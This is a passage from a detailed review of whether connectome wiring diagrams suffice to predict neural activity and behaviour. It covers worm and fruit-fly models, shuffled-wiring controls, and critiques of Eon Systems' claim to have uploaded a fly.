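Suppose neuron A excites B with strength 0.5, B excites C with strength 0.5, and A also inhibits C directly with strength 0.25. If we stimulate A with an input of 1, B settles at 0.5. C receives 0.25 from B and −0.25 from A, so it settles at 0 and shows no lasting response to A, even though a working synapse connects them. If we remove that synapse, C settles at 0.25, so it responds to A without a direct connection. The worm data include both connected pairs that don't respond and unconnected pairs that do, and a network that signals only through synapses can produce both.

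So the comparison mainly shows that modules and hubs in a wiring diagram are a poor guide to where signals go. It is only weak evidence about whether an emulation could work from the wiring. To test the wiring itself, someone has to find suitable values for M and see how well they predict the responses.

### Fitting the strengths to recordings

In *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, Creamer, Leifer and Pillow (2024) used a linear model that included random noise. They fitted its connection strengths to recordings from the atlas experiment but allowed a connection only where the connectome has a synapse. They then stimulated neurons in the model and compared the results with responses in worms they had not used for fitting. The model predicted these responses 92 per cent as well as repeat measurements of them did.

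This result depended on the wiring. Models with the same number of connections in shuffled places did much worse, and adding connections that aren't in the connectome didn't improve the predictions. Leifer, who worked on both this study and the atlas, told The Transmitter that "most signaling is happening along the wires".

The 92 per cent is relative to how repeatable the responses are. For example, if responses in one group of worms had a correlation of 0.5 with those in another, a model whose predictions had a correlation of 0.46 with the measured responses would score 92 per cent. This may partly explain why the result looks so much better than the earlier fit by Randi and colleagues, who used a different model and compared it with the measurements directly.

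A fitted model can also make good predictions for the wrong reasons. RID's peptide signals reach neurons that its synapses barely reach, but a model without peptides could reproduce their effects by making some of the intervening synapses too strong. That might explain why extra connections didn't help. Another possible explanation, which Creamer offers in The Transmitter, is that differences between animals hide some of the signalling outside synapses. A good perturbation test would be to remove the connections that stand in for peptides and see whether the model behaves like an *unc-31* mutant. If the model has the right strengths for the real synapses, it should have no such connections to remove.

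Smaller models have had similar partial success. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* models a core group of neurons that switch the worm between forward and backward movement and are driven by more than a hundred others. According to the preprint, *A data-driven biophysical network model* (2025), the model's anatomy comes from the connectome and its physiological parameters from whole-brain imaging and electrical recordings. The model switches direction realistically but misses some subtler responses in the measured signalling maps.

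These models support the weak form of the calibration claim. The connectome greatly narrowed the possible explanations of the worm's activity, but the modellers needed recordings to estimate the strengths of the connections, and recordings from some worms were enough to predict the typical responses of others. The models provide little evidence about the strong form, because the modellers weren't trying to reproduce what makes one worm different from another.

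### What 113 worms can't show

In the atlas, stimulating one neuron often produced a response in another on one trial but not on the next. The response's size, timing and even sign could vary, both between worms and within the same worm. Averaging can make such a pair of neurons look unconnected. If a stimulus excites a neuron in half the worms and inhibits it in the rest, the average response is close to zero, even though the neuron responded in every worm.

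Some of this variation comes from what the worm's brain is doing at the time. Atanas, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans*, found that the activity of some neurons reflects different aspects of behaviour as the animal's state changes. In the simulations of *Ensemble dynamics and information flow deduction from whole-brain imaging data*, the activity that follows the stimulation of a neuron also depends on the activity beforehand. This means that an emulation's parameters have to make it respond correctly in each state it enters, but it doesn't support the state claim. Worms can also learn within minutes, and according to *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity*, connections averaged across trials can't explain such rapid changes in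 behaviour.

The measurements probably exaggerate the mismatch. Randi and colleagues imaged calcium in the nucleus of each neuron twice a second, so they could miss small or brief changes in voltage. They could also detect inhibition only in neurons that were already active, so some wired pairs that seemed unresponsive may have been inhibitory. They found that 11 per cent of the functional connections were inhibitory and consider this a minimum. After receiving the drug that switches on the light-sensitive protein, the engineered worms also moved unusually slowly, averaging 0.02 millimetres a second compared with 0.15 for normal worms.

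Nobody yet knows how much of the mismatch each of these causes explains. The mutants' responses still fitted the anatomical model poorly, so chemicals released outside synapses can't be the entire explanation. The rest could come from wrong assumptions about ion channels and receptors, changes in state, or noise, which are hard to separate using pooled data.

### Wiring, molecules and activity from one worm

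Boyden and Körding (2025), in *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, propose collecting all the data from the same animal, because the existing maps of wiring, gene expression and activity come from different worms and are hard to combine. Researchers would stimulate neurons in a living worm and record the responses, then preserve that worm and map its wiring and molecules. The mapping could use expansion microscopy, which swells preserved tissue so that a microscope can pick out finer detail. They would repeat this in many worms and use the results to learn how a neuron's molecules determine its electrical behaviour.

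This would allow a much more direct test of the calibration claim. Researchers could build a model from most of the worms, give it only the scan of one of the remaining worms, and use it to predict the responses they had already recorded from that worm. They could then swap in a different worm's scan and see whether the predictions got worse. If each worm's own scan gave clearly better predictions, and these came close to the limit set by how repeatable its responses are, the strong form of the claim would be false for *C. elegans*. Preserved structure would be enough to recover an individual's parameters, once researchers had learned from other worms' recordings how to interpret it.

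If another worm's scan worked just as well, the result would be harder to interpret. The scan might have missed an important molecule, the model might not use a recorded molecule correctly, or the worms might be too similar for the test to detect any difference. Boyden and Körding suggest checking such models by removing an ion channel from the simulation and comparing the result with a worm that lacks the channel's gene, which could help show whether the problem is in the model. Training some of the worms beforehand would make them less alike. A good scan should then reveal which worms had learned something, and the model should predict how the learning changed their responses.

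## How far can a fly's activity be predicted from its wiring alone?

Worm modellers had a complete connectome but knew little about how most of the neurons behave. Fly researchers know more, because they have recorded from the fly's visual system for decades and have genetic tools that switch many cell types on or off individually. They can build a model from the connectome and then check it against recordings that were not used to build it. The results are the best evidence so far that wiring constrains activity, though almost every model needed some information that the connectome lacks.

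### A model that learned to see motion

Behind each of a fly's eyes lies an optic lobe, made of repeating columns that match the facets of the eye. Many of its cell types appear once in every column. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, used this regularity to model the part of the lobe that detects motion. They merged several partial reconstructions into one wiring pattern and repeated it across 721 columns, which gave 64 cell types, 45,669 neurons and 1,513,231 connections. The voltage V of each neuron i follows one equation:

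τ dVᵢ/dt = −Vᵢ + V_rest + Σⱼ α σ Nᵢⱼ f(Vⱼ) + eᵢ

The connectome supplies N, the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i. The sign σ is +1 for an excitatory connection and −1 for an inhibitory one. The researchers inferred it mostly from the genes each cell type expresses. The function f is zero until the sending neuron's voltage passes a threshold, then rises linearly. The last term, e, is the light falling on the photoreceptors.

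The unknowns are the time constant τ, which sets how quickly a neuron responds, its resting voltage V_rest, and α, the strength of a single synapse. Lappalainen and colleagues assumed that all neurons of one type share a time constant and a resting voltage, and that α is the same for every connection from one given type to another. These assumptions leave the model with 65 time constants, 65 resting voltages (one sprawling cell type counts twice) and 604 synapse strengths, or 734 unknowns in all. A network of this size without a connectome to restrict it would have about 2.2 billion.

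To find the 734 numbers, the researchers trained the model to detect motion in clips from *Sintel*, a computer-animated film that comes with a record of the true motion at every point in the picture. A small second network, the decoder, estimated the motion from the model's activity, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusted both to reduce the error. The decoder received the activity from only one instant at a time, so the model neurons had to compare the frames. The researchers trained 50 models this way, without using any recordings of neural activity.

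They then compared the models with 26 published studies of real flies. Experiments had shown whether each of 32 cell types responds more strongly to light getting brighter or getting darker. The median prediction across the models was right for all 32, and the model that did best at the task was right for 30. Random guessing would get about 16 right. The models also correctly identified T4 and T5, the fly's best-known motion detectors, as motion-sensitive, with T4 responding to moving bright edges and T5 to moving dark ones. But they were wrong about Tm4, one of the cells that feed T5. The simulated cell's voltage rose in response to a small flash of light, while the real cell's voltage falls.

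### What random parameters got right

A control experiment helps separate the effect of the wiring from that of the training. Lappalainen and colleagues built another 50 models with the same wiring but random parameters, and trained only the decoder. These models still predicted brightness preferences accurately but did badly on direction.

A cell's brightness preference depends mainly on the signs of the connections, meaning whether they excite or inhibit. Photoreceptors mostly inhibit the next cells in line, so those cells respond when the light dims. If one of them inhibits a third cell, the third cell responds when the light gets brighter. Changing the strength or speed of these connections usually doesn't change this preference, and other versions of the model stayed accurate on brightness as long as they had the right signs.

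A T4 cell's response to the direction of motion depends on timing as well as wiring. The cell receives quick excitation from one point in the fly's view and slower inhibition from a neighbouring point. Suppose excitation takes 10 milliseconds to arrive, inhibition takes 50, and a moving edge takes 40 milliseconds to get from one point to the other. If the edge reaches the excitatory point first, excitation arrives at 10 milliseconds and inhibition at 90, so the cell has time to respond. If the edge comes from the other side, both arrive at 50 milliseconds and cancel out. If inhibition were as fast as excitation, the two signals would arrive 40 milliseconds apart whichever way the edge moved and would not cancel in either direction, even though the wiring was the same.

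So wiring and signs are nearly enough to predict brightness preference. Predicting direction preference also required the training task, which builds in the knowledge, gained from decades of experiments, that this part of the brain detects motion. The builder of an emulation would need an equivalent task for every circuit, and it is hard to say what task would produce the correct parameters in a circuit that stores someone's childhood memories.

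Even a good task may not single out the right parameters. The 50 models disagreed about T4c, a subtype of T4 that responds to upward motion in real flies. T4c preferred upward motion in one group of models, downward motion in another, and neither in the rest. The groups' average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the models with T4c backwards were only about 0.4 per cent worse than the correct ones. Those models also swapped the brightness preferences of two cells that inhibit T4 neurons. A recording of T4c from a real fly would rule them out, and the remaining models get the other two cells right as well. This illustrates the weak form of the calibration claim, since one recording from any normal fly settles the behaviour of several cell types.

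Models built only from which cell types connect, without the connections between individual cells, predicted activity poorly. Models also did no better than those with random parameters when the researchers merged the 37 excitatory types into one group and the 22 inhibitory types into another. Merging the four subtypes of T4 did not make the models worse. These results support Seung's "parts list", at least in a part of the brain that contains hundreds of near-identical copies of each cell.

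Lappalainen and colleagues suspected that sparse wiring had helped, and tested the idea on artificial networks that recognize handwritten digits. They copied each network's connections, but not their strengths, into a new network, trained it on the same digits, and compared the activity of matching neurons. The median correlation was 0.85 when 10 per cent of the possible connections were present, and 0.38 when 80 per cent were. With fewer connections, training has fewer strengths to get wrong. When the copies also received rough estimates of the strengths, the correlation stayed above 0.9 however dense the network was.

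### A whole brain with one adjustable number

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, did without training altogether. They turned the connectome of an adult fly's brain into a network of 127,400 spiking neurons, all of which follow the same equations:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest))/T

dg/dt = −g/τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V_rest is −52 millivolts, and g is the input from other neurons, in millivolts. When a neuron fires, it changes g in every neuron it contacts by 0.275 millivolts per synapse, upwards if the firing neuron is excitatory and downwards if it is inhibitory. The input then fades with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds, and the voltage follows it more slowly, with a time constant T of 20 milliseconds. When a neuron's voltage reaches −45 millivolts, it fires and its voltage returns to V_rest.

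With these values, one spike at one synapse raises the voltage by at most about 0.04 millivolts. A resting neuron therefore needs about 160 excitatory synapses active at almost the same moment to fire, or fewer if they are active repeatedly.

The 0.275 was the only free parameter. Shiu and colleagues chose it so that when the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis for feeding, fired at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. The other values came from earlier recordings and models, including the spiking model of part of the fly's compass in *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model* (Kakaria and de Bivort, 2017). Shiu and colleagues' model therefore used recordings, but only from other flies and only as a handful of values that every neuron shares.

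The model omits neuron shape, gap junctions and neuropeptides, and it treats dopamine and serotonin as ordinary excitatory transmitters. It uses the connectome's predicted transmitters and treats glutamate as inhibitory, although in flies glutamate can be either inhibitory or excitatory. When the researchers made glutamate excitatory instead, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model. Every neuron in the model is also silent until something stimulates it.

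Even so, the model did well. Earlier experiments had found ten cell types that respond to sugar and can trigger feeding. All ten responded to sugar in the model, and eight could activate MN9. In a larger test, the researchers used light to activate 106 cell types, one at a time, in living flies. The model predicted that 11 would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. Four of the other 95 also did.

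One of the surprising predictions involved a group of taste neurons called Ir94e, which researchers had thought attracted flies to weak salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed MN9 except when the sugar signal was strong. When Shiu and colleagues then activated them in flies tasting sugar, the flies extended the proboscis less often for a weak sugar solution, but not for one 20 times as concentrated.

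The model also worked for antennal grooming, although the researchers had set its free parameter using data on feeding. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, JO-CE through 103 synapses and JO-F through 78. Based on these counts alone, both should activate it. In the model, only JO-CE activated it strongly, and recordings from living flies showed the same result. JO-F also contacts three cells that appear to inhibit the grooming neuron, and silencing those cells in the model let JO-F activate it. As in the worm, a connection can have little visible effect if an indirect route counteracts it.

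Overall, 91 per cent of 164 predictions agreed with experiment. That figure makes the model look better than it is, because most of the 106 cell types in the large test have nothing to do with the proboscis. Answering "no" every time would have been right for 92 of them, or 87 per cent, compared with 95 per cent for the model. Without that test, the model's accuracy was 84 per cent. Most of the predictions were only about whether a neuron takes part, because Shiu and colleagues didn't expect the model's absolute firing rates to be accurate.

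The model's failures suggest what it leaves out. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis but does nothing in the model. Phantom is inhibitory, and the researchers suspect that it works by silencing another inhibitory neuron, which frees the feeding circuit. In the model, that neuron is already silent, so inhibiting it changes nothing. Another cell type, Usnea, strongly affects feeding in flies but not in the model. Disabling a gene that cells need to make neuropeptides had the same effect as silencing Usnea, so Usnea probably releases them.

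### Comparing real wiring with scrambled wiring

To check whether the exact connections mattered, Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection weights at random 100 times. Sugar activated MN9 in every run with the real connectome but in only one of the shuffled versions. The comparison favored the real connectome, though, because the researchers had chosen a synapse strength that let sugar activate MN9 through the real wiring, then used the same strength in the shuffled brains.

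Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, uses Lappalainen's trained models to show how misleading such comparisons can be. Liu reversed the spatial direction of every connection, which amounts to turning the network upside down. With the original decoder and parameters, the reversed network's error was 7.01, compared with 5.25 for the real wiring and 5.74 for wiring whose spatial pattern Liu had scrambled. The reversed network did worse than the scrambled one because its decoder fitted a different arrangement. With the decoder turned to match, the reversed network's error can come within about 0.07 of the original's.

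Liu recommends tuning each version of the wiring separately, and only within limits set by measurements of real neurons. Until someone does this for Shiu's model, the grooming results are better evidence that its wiring matters than the shuffling results are, because the researchers hadn't tuned anything to make grooming work.

### Tuning the compass

The fly's compass is a harder test than feeding, because it has to keep a bump of activity going with no input. In theory this takes very precise wiring, but real compass wiring is irregular. Suppose something pushes the bump a little way round the ring. In a perfect compass, it stays at its new position. If a flaw makes the displacement shrink by 1 per cent at each step, the bump will have slid a third of the way back after 40 steps (0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67).

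Biswas and colleagues averaged out the irregularities in the wiring by grouping the compass neurons into eight units and making the connections perfectly symmetrical. They then multiplied the synapse counts by adjustable factors, using four in all: one for connections among the compass neurons, one for connections among a group of inhibitory neurons called Δ7, and one for each direction between the two groups. They found three kinds of solution that match the recorded activity of the compass neurons but differ in the activity of the Δ7 neurons. Recordings from the Δ7 neurons could show which is right.

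*From Synapses to Dynamics*, presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, starts from the raw, irregular connectome. It uses machine learning to estimate the missing parameters for whole cell types instead of individual neurons. With the learned values, the network could hold a bump of activity at any heading and move it accurately across a range of turning speeds. The irregular wiring could therefore support a compass, but this result depended on the learned parameters as well as the wiring.

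Liu measured how much the parameters matter by trying 400 random settings of six of them in a 155-neuron version of the circuit. The real wiring held a bump in 42 per cent of the settings, and randomly rewired circuits never did. The comparison was fair, because the real wiring also did better when each version had its own best settings. It scored 0.88, where 1 is a perfect memory of the heading, and the rewired circuits scored below 0.29. In this model the wiring is necessary, but most settings fail even with it. Whether a setting works depends largely on the balance between excitation and inhibition.

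Training can find parameter settings that a random search would miss, but those settings may be very fragile. Yad and Nabila (2026), in *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, trained networks on the compass wiring of four flies until the networks held a heading to within 1.6 degrees. Changing all the weights by 1 per cent raised the error to between 10 and 28 degrees. Moving the trained parameters to another fly's wiring gave a typical error of 82 to 92 degrees, no better than guessing.

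The parameters could fail even on a second version of the same fly's connectome. Two versions differed only in how software had filtered out weak connections, yet moving the parameters between them produced errors of 13 to 74 degrees. In another set of networks, trained with added noise, the researchers tried to repair such failures by adjusting about 30 numbers, one per cell type. This reduced the median error between differently filtered versions to 8 degrees, but the error was still 57 degrees between flies and 61 degrees between two maps of one fly made with different synapse-detection programs.

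If real brains are like these models, a scan would have to measure synapses with extreme accuracy, and parameter values from one brain wouldn't fit another even when the cell types match. The weak form of the calibration claim would then require a rule for adjusting those values to each new brain. But the models are probably more fragile than real fly brains. A living fly's synapses presumably vary by more than 1 per cent, and its compass drifts gradually in darkness instead of collapsing. Training with noise also made the networks more robust, though at a moderate noise level it raised their error on their own wiring from 0.6 to 11.7 degrees.

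### What any similar wiring would do

Some of what these models do may not depend on the exact connections. Any network with the same number of connections per neuron and the same mix of strengths might do it too. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (Therianos, 2026) tested this on the brain of a fruit fly larva. Therianos took the 2,825 neurons in its densely linked core, gave them all the same simple response, and fed in random noise, tuning only the overall scale of the weights.

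For comparison, Therianos made 1,000 rewired versions of the network, in which every neuron kept its number of inputs and outputs and the total strength of its outputs, but the connections went to different neurons. The network's overall responsiveness barely changed. One measure, which compares the largest amplification in a single step with the long-run rate, was 1.325 for the real wiring, averaged 1.309 for the rewired versions, and was 2.079 for a completely random network. The number of independent activity patterns the network could carry was also almost the same after rewiring, once the noise reached every neuron. A model that reproduces only features like these is therefore poor evidence that the exact wiring matters.

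The wiring did affect where the activity went. When noise entered through only a few neurons, activity stayed within a fifth of the core in the real wiring, but spread to two thirds of the core in the rewired versions and to all of it in the random network. The feeding and grooming predictions rely on this kind of confinement. Even when the sugar-sensing neurons in Shiu's model fire 200 times a second, only 455 of its 127,400 neurons respond.

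The exact wiring also gives the mushroom body, the insect's centre for learning, a larger role than the rewired versions do. The activity of a network like this is a mixture of modes, which are patterns that keep their shape as they grow or fade. The mushroom body has 8 per cent of the core's neurons but 44 per cent of the weight in driving the four leading modes. In the rewired versions, its share averaged 21 per cent and never passed 32. "Driving" is a mathematical term here, and these figures don't show that the mushroom body controls the rest of a living larva's brain.

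Of all these models, Therianos's comes closest to using wiring alone, but it is also the only one that doesn't predict activity in a living animal. It describes what one simple equation does on the larva's wiring. To predict what real neurons do, the other models also needed a task, a known response to sugar or a requirement that the bump stay still.

### Where the predictions fail

Wiring can suggest what neurons do before anyone records from them. *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (Seung, 2024) uses the connections of six cell types in the optic lobe to predict that these cells respond to the local orientation of what the fly sees. The paper leaves this prediction for experiments to test.

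A fly's wiring predicts some properties of its neurons' visual responses better than others. In *Infrequent strong connections constrain connectomic predictions of neuronal function* (2025), Currier and Clandinin measured the visual responses of 91 fly cell types and compared them with predictions from the connectome. The predictions were accurate for orientation but surprisingly poor for the size of the area that a cell responds to. The recordings showed no tendency for larger neurons to respond to larger areas, according to The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, although many models assume one. Cell types with similar connections also didn't always respond alike. Clandinin compares the simulations to a pointillist painting, which gives a fair picture from a distance but not up close.

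Activity in learning circuits is even harder to predict from wiring. Liu also modelled the adult fly's mushroom body as it learned whether each of 60 odours was good or bad. Odours activate neurons called Kenyon cells, and the result depended on what share of the active cells belonged to one subtype, α′β′. When that share was low, the real output wiring did better than wiring scrambled across subtypes. But imaging of living flies suggests that α′β′ cells make up about 44 per cent of the active Kenyon cells. In a range around that share, the model with the real wiring learned well enough in only one of 120 settings, and the scrambled versions did better.

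Flies do learn odours, so the model must be missing something. A modeller who adjusted these cells' excitability until the model learned would have ended up with a working circuit in which the wrong cells were active. It took recordings to expose the mistake, because the model would still have performed well on the task.

The vision and feeding models predict how a typical fly responds to a stimulus, but not what its brain does without one, or how hunger and sleep change its responses through neuromodulators. The wiring and the recordings came from different flies, so the models' success is good evidence that a builder can learn a lot about typical responses without recording from the mapped brain. Like the success of the worm models, it reveals little about what makes one animal different from another.

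## Does lifelike behaviour show that a wiring diagram is enough?

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems connected Shiu's fly brain model to a simulated body. It released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean itself and then eats. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, chief executive Michael Andregg (2026) called the fly "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". He listed four ingredients: the connections, their synapse counts, a map of which neurons excite and which inhibit, and one simple equation used for every neuron. If those were enough for a working fly, the calibration claim would be doubtful, because almost nothing on the list comes from recordings.

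Andregg didn't explain the 91 per cent figure, but it matches the score that Shiu's model got before it had a body. If the figure comes from there, it doesn't measure how the virtual fly behaves.

### How the virtual fly works

Two days later Eon Systems published a much more careful account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). It describes a loop. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar or dust gathering on the antennae, activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds. Software then reads a few descending neurons, the cells that carry commands from a fly's brain to its nerve cord, and converts their activity into simple instructions. Controllers in the simulated body carry out these instructions for another 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses, and the loop starts again.

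A neuron called oDN1 sets the forward speed, DNa01 and DNa02 steer, and the motor neuron MN9 starts feeding. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, but Eon uses only a few, and its engineers chose by hand how strongly each one affects the body. Lappalainen's visual model also runs, but Eon calls its activity "decorative" because it hardly influences what the simulated fly does.

Eon compares this arrangement to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine. That works for predicting the path, but Eon's model leaves out much of the fly's engine, the nerve cord, whose roughly 15,000 neurons turn the brain's commands into leg movements. The company acknowledges this and other gaps, including hunger, hormones and learning, and writes that the results "should not yet be interpreted as a proof that structure alone is sufficient"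 for everything a fly does.

### Where the walking comes from

The simulated body is NeuroMechFly, which Wang-Chen, Stimpfling and colleagues built from detailed anatomy and describe in *NeuroMechFly v2, simulating embodied sensorimotor control in adult Drosophila* (2024). Its standard walking controller replays steps recorded from a real fly. Six linked oscillators, one for each leg, time the steps so that three legs swing while the other three stay on the ground, and extra rules free a leg that gets stuck. Stimpfling and Wang-Chen explain in *Encapsulating custom code into Gym environments* that the controller needs only two numbers as commands, one for each side of the body. With 1.2 on the left and 0.2 on the right, the left legs take steps six times as large as the right legs do, and the fly turns right.

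The body can walk and find food without any brain model. Wang-Chen and colleagues steered it to an attractive odour and away from two unpleasant ones with a rule that compared the smell on the two sides of its head. A script that made the body groom when dusty, eat when touching sugar and otherwise walk towards the stronger taste would probably produce a video much like Eon's.

The Carboncopies Foundation, which works on brain emulation, argues in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that such a body hides errors. If the brain model sends a noisy or badly timed command, the controller still turns it into a tidy step. The virtual world may also be so simple that only one action makes sense at any moment. The connectome still contributed to the behaviour of Eon's fly, since signals from taste and touch had to travel through the wiring to the right descending neurons. But Shiu and colleagues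 had already tested that kind of routing against living flies in 2024, and the video adds little to their evidence.

Accounts differ on how Eon made the controllers. Eon describes slight changes to NeuroMechFly's existing controllers and mentions imitation learning, in which software learns to copy recorded movements. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon used deep reinforcement learning, in which a network improves by trial and error in pursuit of a reward. The published NeuroMechFly walking controller needed neither, and *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion* calls it "heuristically designed". Eon's account isn't detailed enough to show which method it used. In every version, the leg movements come from outside the connectome, and the controller can hide a bad brain model. A hand-built controller can do this because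 it needs so little input from the brain model, and a trained one because it can adapt to whatever the brain model produces.

### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) built a deliberately absurd example of the second problem by giving a simulated fly body the connectome of *C. elegans*, a legless worm. They set the strengths of the worm's connections from synapse counts and kept them fixed. They randomly mixed readings from 148 sensors in the fly's body and fed them to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, so a neuron that detects chemicals might receive the angle of a fly's knee. An artificial neural network converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at 42 points in the fly's legs. They trained only this output network, using reinforcement learning that rewarded it for matching the joint movements of real flies.

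The resulting model walked very realistically. Brunton and colleagues conclude that lifelike behaviour doesn't require a lifelike brain model, and they call their own model "scientifically meaningless". Their finding makes it hard to treat good walking as evidence for a connectome whenever a trained network connects the neurons to the legs.

*The digital sphinx* has less force against Eon if Eon's controllers were mostly hand-built, because then there was no output network to compensate for the wrong wiring. It also doesn't show that the worm's wiring was useless. Brunton and colleagues say a randomly connected network would have done just as well, but they didn't run one, and the reviews published with the paper ask for that control. One reviewer points out that worms also move rhythmically, so their wiring might have supplied a rhythm that the output network could use. The reviewer suspects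 that visual navigation or a compass would be harder to fake, and asks how anyone would have spotted the problem if the model had contained a fly's brain and sensible sensory connections.

### Controls with shuffled wiring

One test is to scramble the wiring and see whether the behaviour persists. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) describes a common method, in which software replaces two connections, A to B and C to D, with A to D and C to B. Each neuron keeps the same number of inputs and outputs, as in Therianos's rewired larval brains.

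Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, ran this control on a model of the fly connectome trained to move a simulated body. In the sharpest turns, the model missed the target angle by 8.3 degrees with the real wiring and by 13.6 degrees with the rewired version. An ordinary artificial network with no fly wiring missed by 13.9 degrees. So the real wiring helped, but a network whose neurons were connected to the wrong partners could also learn to walk. The model treats glutamate as excitatory, the assumption that disrupted the bitter-taste response in Shiu's model, but training apparently compensated for that as well.

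Training can remove the real wiring's advantage. Liu's untrained compass circuits never held a heading once their wiring was scrambled. Yad and Nabila describe an earlier experiment with trained networks that used compass wiring from the complete map of a male fly's nervous system. The real wiring held a heading more accurately than 24 of 30 rewired versions, a result that would occur about 23 per cent of the time by chance. When the networks also had to keep track of turns, all 30 rewired versions did better than the real one.

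Shuffling can also mislead, because a scrambled brain that does well may have gained a useful connection the fly never had. *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (Park, 2026) reports this problem in simulated foragers. In the fly, only 0.012 per cent of the output from the smell neurons goes straight to the groups of descending neurons. Two standard shuffles raised that share to more than 10 per cent, which gave the scrambled brains a shortcut from smell to movement. When Park added the shortcut to the real connectome, foraging improved in all ten runs.

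Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, avoided most of these problems. They modelled the leg circuits of two male flies, using about 10,000 neurons for each. One of the circuits came from the complete male map. They trained none of the connections, drove the circuits only through a pair of neurons that start forward walking, and read the output directly from the leg motor neurons. They adjusted three overall settings, trying the same 132 combinations on every network, real or rewired, and keeping the best for each. They also wrote down in advance what would count as success.

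Many of the rewired circuits were at least as rhythmic as the real ones, so the reviewer was right to be suspicious of rhythm. But walking also requires the muscles that bend a joint to alternate with the muscles that straighten it. On a scale where 1 is perfect alternation and negative values mean that opposing muscles work together, the circuit from the complete map scored 0.31, and none of its rewired versions scored above 0.15. The other fly's circuit scored 0.17, and its rewired versions scored at most 0.08. In the real wiring, neurons that excite one muscle group tend to inhibit the opposing group through an intermediate cell. When the researchers swapped inputs between opposing groups, the alternation disappeared, but most of it remained when they swapped inputs within a group.

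This result is better evidence for the wiring than any video of a walking fly, but it is modest, since 0.31 is far from 1 and the alternation was strongest at the joint where the leg meets the body.

### An untrained brain that finds food

*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) came much closer to what Eon had announced. Its model covers the 172,433 neurons of one female fly's brain and nerve cord and keeps Shiu's parameters unchanged. Two fixed rules connect it to the NeuroMechFly body. One turns smells and approaching objects into sensory firing, and the other turns the firing of leg motor neurons into steps.

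Twenty simulated flies, each with a different random start, searched nine arenas for 32 odour sources hidden behind walls and reached 95 per cent of them. With rewired brains they reached 18 per cent, and a random walk at the same speed reached 7 per cent. Simulated flies that repeated the successful flies' leg commands with their senses switched off reached only 2 per cent, so success depended on responding to the odours.

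The gap between 95 and 18 per cent probably overstates what the wiring contributes. The stepping rule also uses the mushroom body's output neurons, some of which make a real fly approach a smell while others make the fly avoid it. Rewiring changes those neurons' inputs but not the rule, so the scrambled brains used an interface designed for a different network, much as Liu's upside-down network used the wrong decoder.

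Minnick and colleagues also ran perturbation tests, which are harder to pass by accident. Testing the model outside the body, they activated neurons in 15 pathways whose effects biologists already knew, again with criteria fixed in advance. Seven pathways passed outright. The escape pathway, which runs from the giant fibre, a neuron that triggers take-off, to the motor neuron for jumping, did not. In a living fly, gap junctions help to link these two cells, but the connectome contains only 13 chemical synapses between them. The signal didn't get through until the researchers added a connection equivalent to about 100 synapses on each side.

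In one of the tests it passed, the model would have turned the fly the wrong way. Activating DNa02 on one side makes a living fly turn towards that side. In the model, it increased the drive to the legs on that side, which met the criterion, but extra drive on one side turns the simulated body away from that side. When Minnick and colleagues gave every neuron weak random input, DNa02 instead reduced the drive on its own side, as it seems to in the animal, although the effect fell just short of their threshold. The background activity was random, so this result doesn't support the state claim. It does suggest that an emulation has to generate a realistic level of ongoing activity before its neurons will have the right effects.

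### Looking inside the model

The Carboncopies Foundation argues that an emulation should be judged by whether its neurons fire in the patterns, sequences and rhythms of a living fly, rather than by whether the simulated fly reaches the food. Requiring an exact match would be unreasonable, because two runs of the same brain tissue soon diverge, but coarser features are a fair test. For instance, the fly's compass should contain a single bump of activity that follows its turns, and the brain should stay active when the fly is idle. Shiu's model fails the second test because its neurons don't fire without input.

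Minnick's model shows why a model's internal activity needs checking. In a living fly, a smell activates 5 to 10 per cent of the mushroom body's Kenyon cells. In the model, with the connectome's synapse counts unaltered, any smell activated about 68 per cent of them, and two different smells activated nearly the same cells. The activity continued after the smell had gone, as it did in the toy population after a push. The researchers brought the activity into the normal range by cutting one class of synapse to 15 per cent of its original strength. They could tell that 68 per cent was wrong only because other scientists had recorded from Kenyon cells in real flies. This is an example of the weak form of the calibration claim.

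### What should count as an upload?

Andregg defended his announcement in an interview with The Verge, *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026). "I don't think of uploading as a binary concept," he said, and he described the fly as a "minimum viable product" with many limitations. He has a point, because nobody knows how much biology an emulation must include, and the first ones will surely be incomplete. Sandberg and Bostrom also treat emulation as a matter of degree, with eleven levels of detail.

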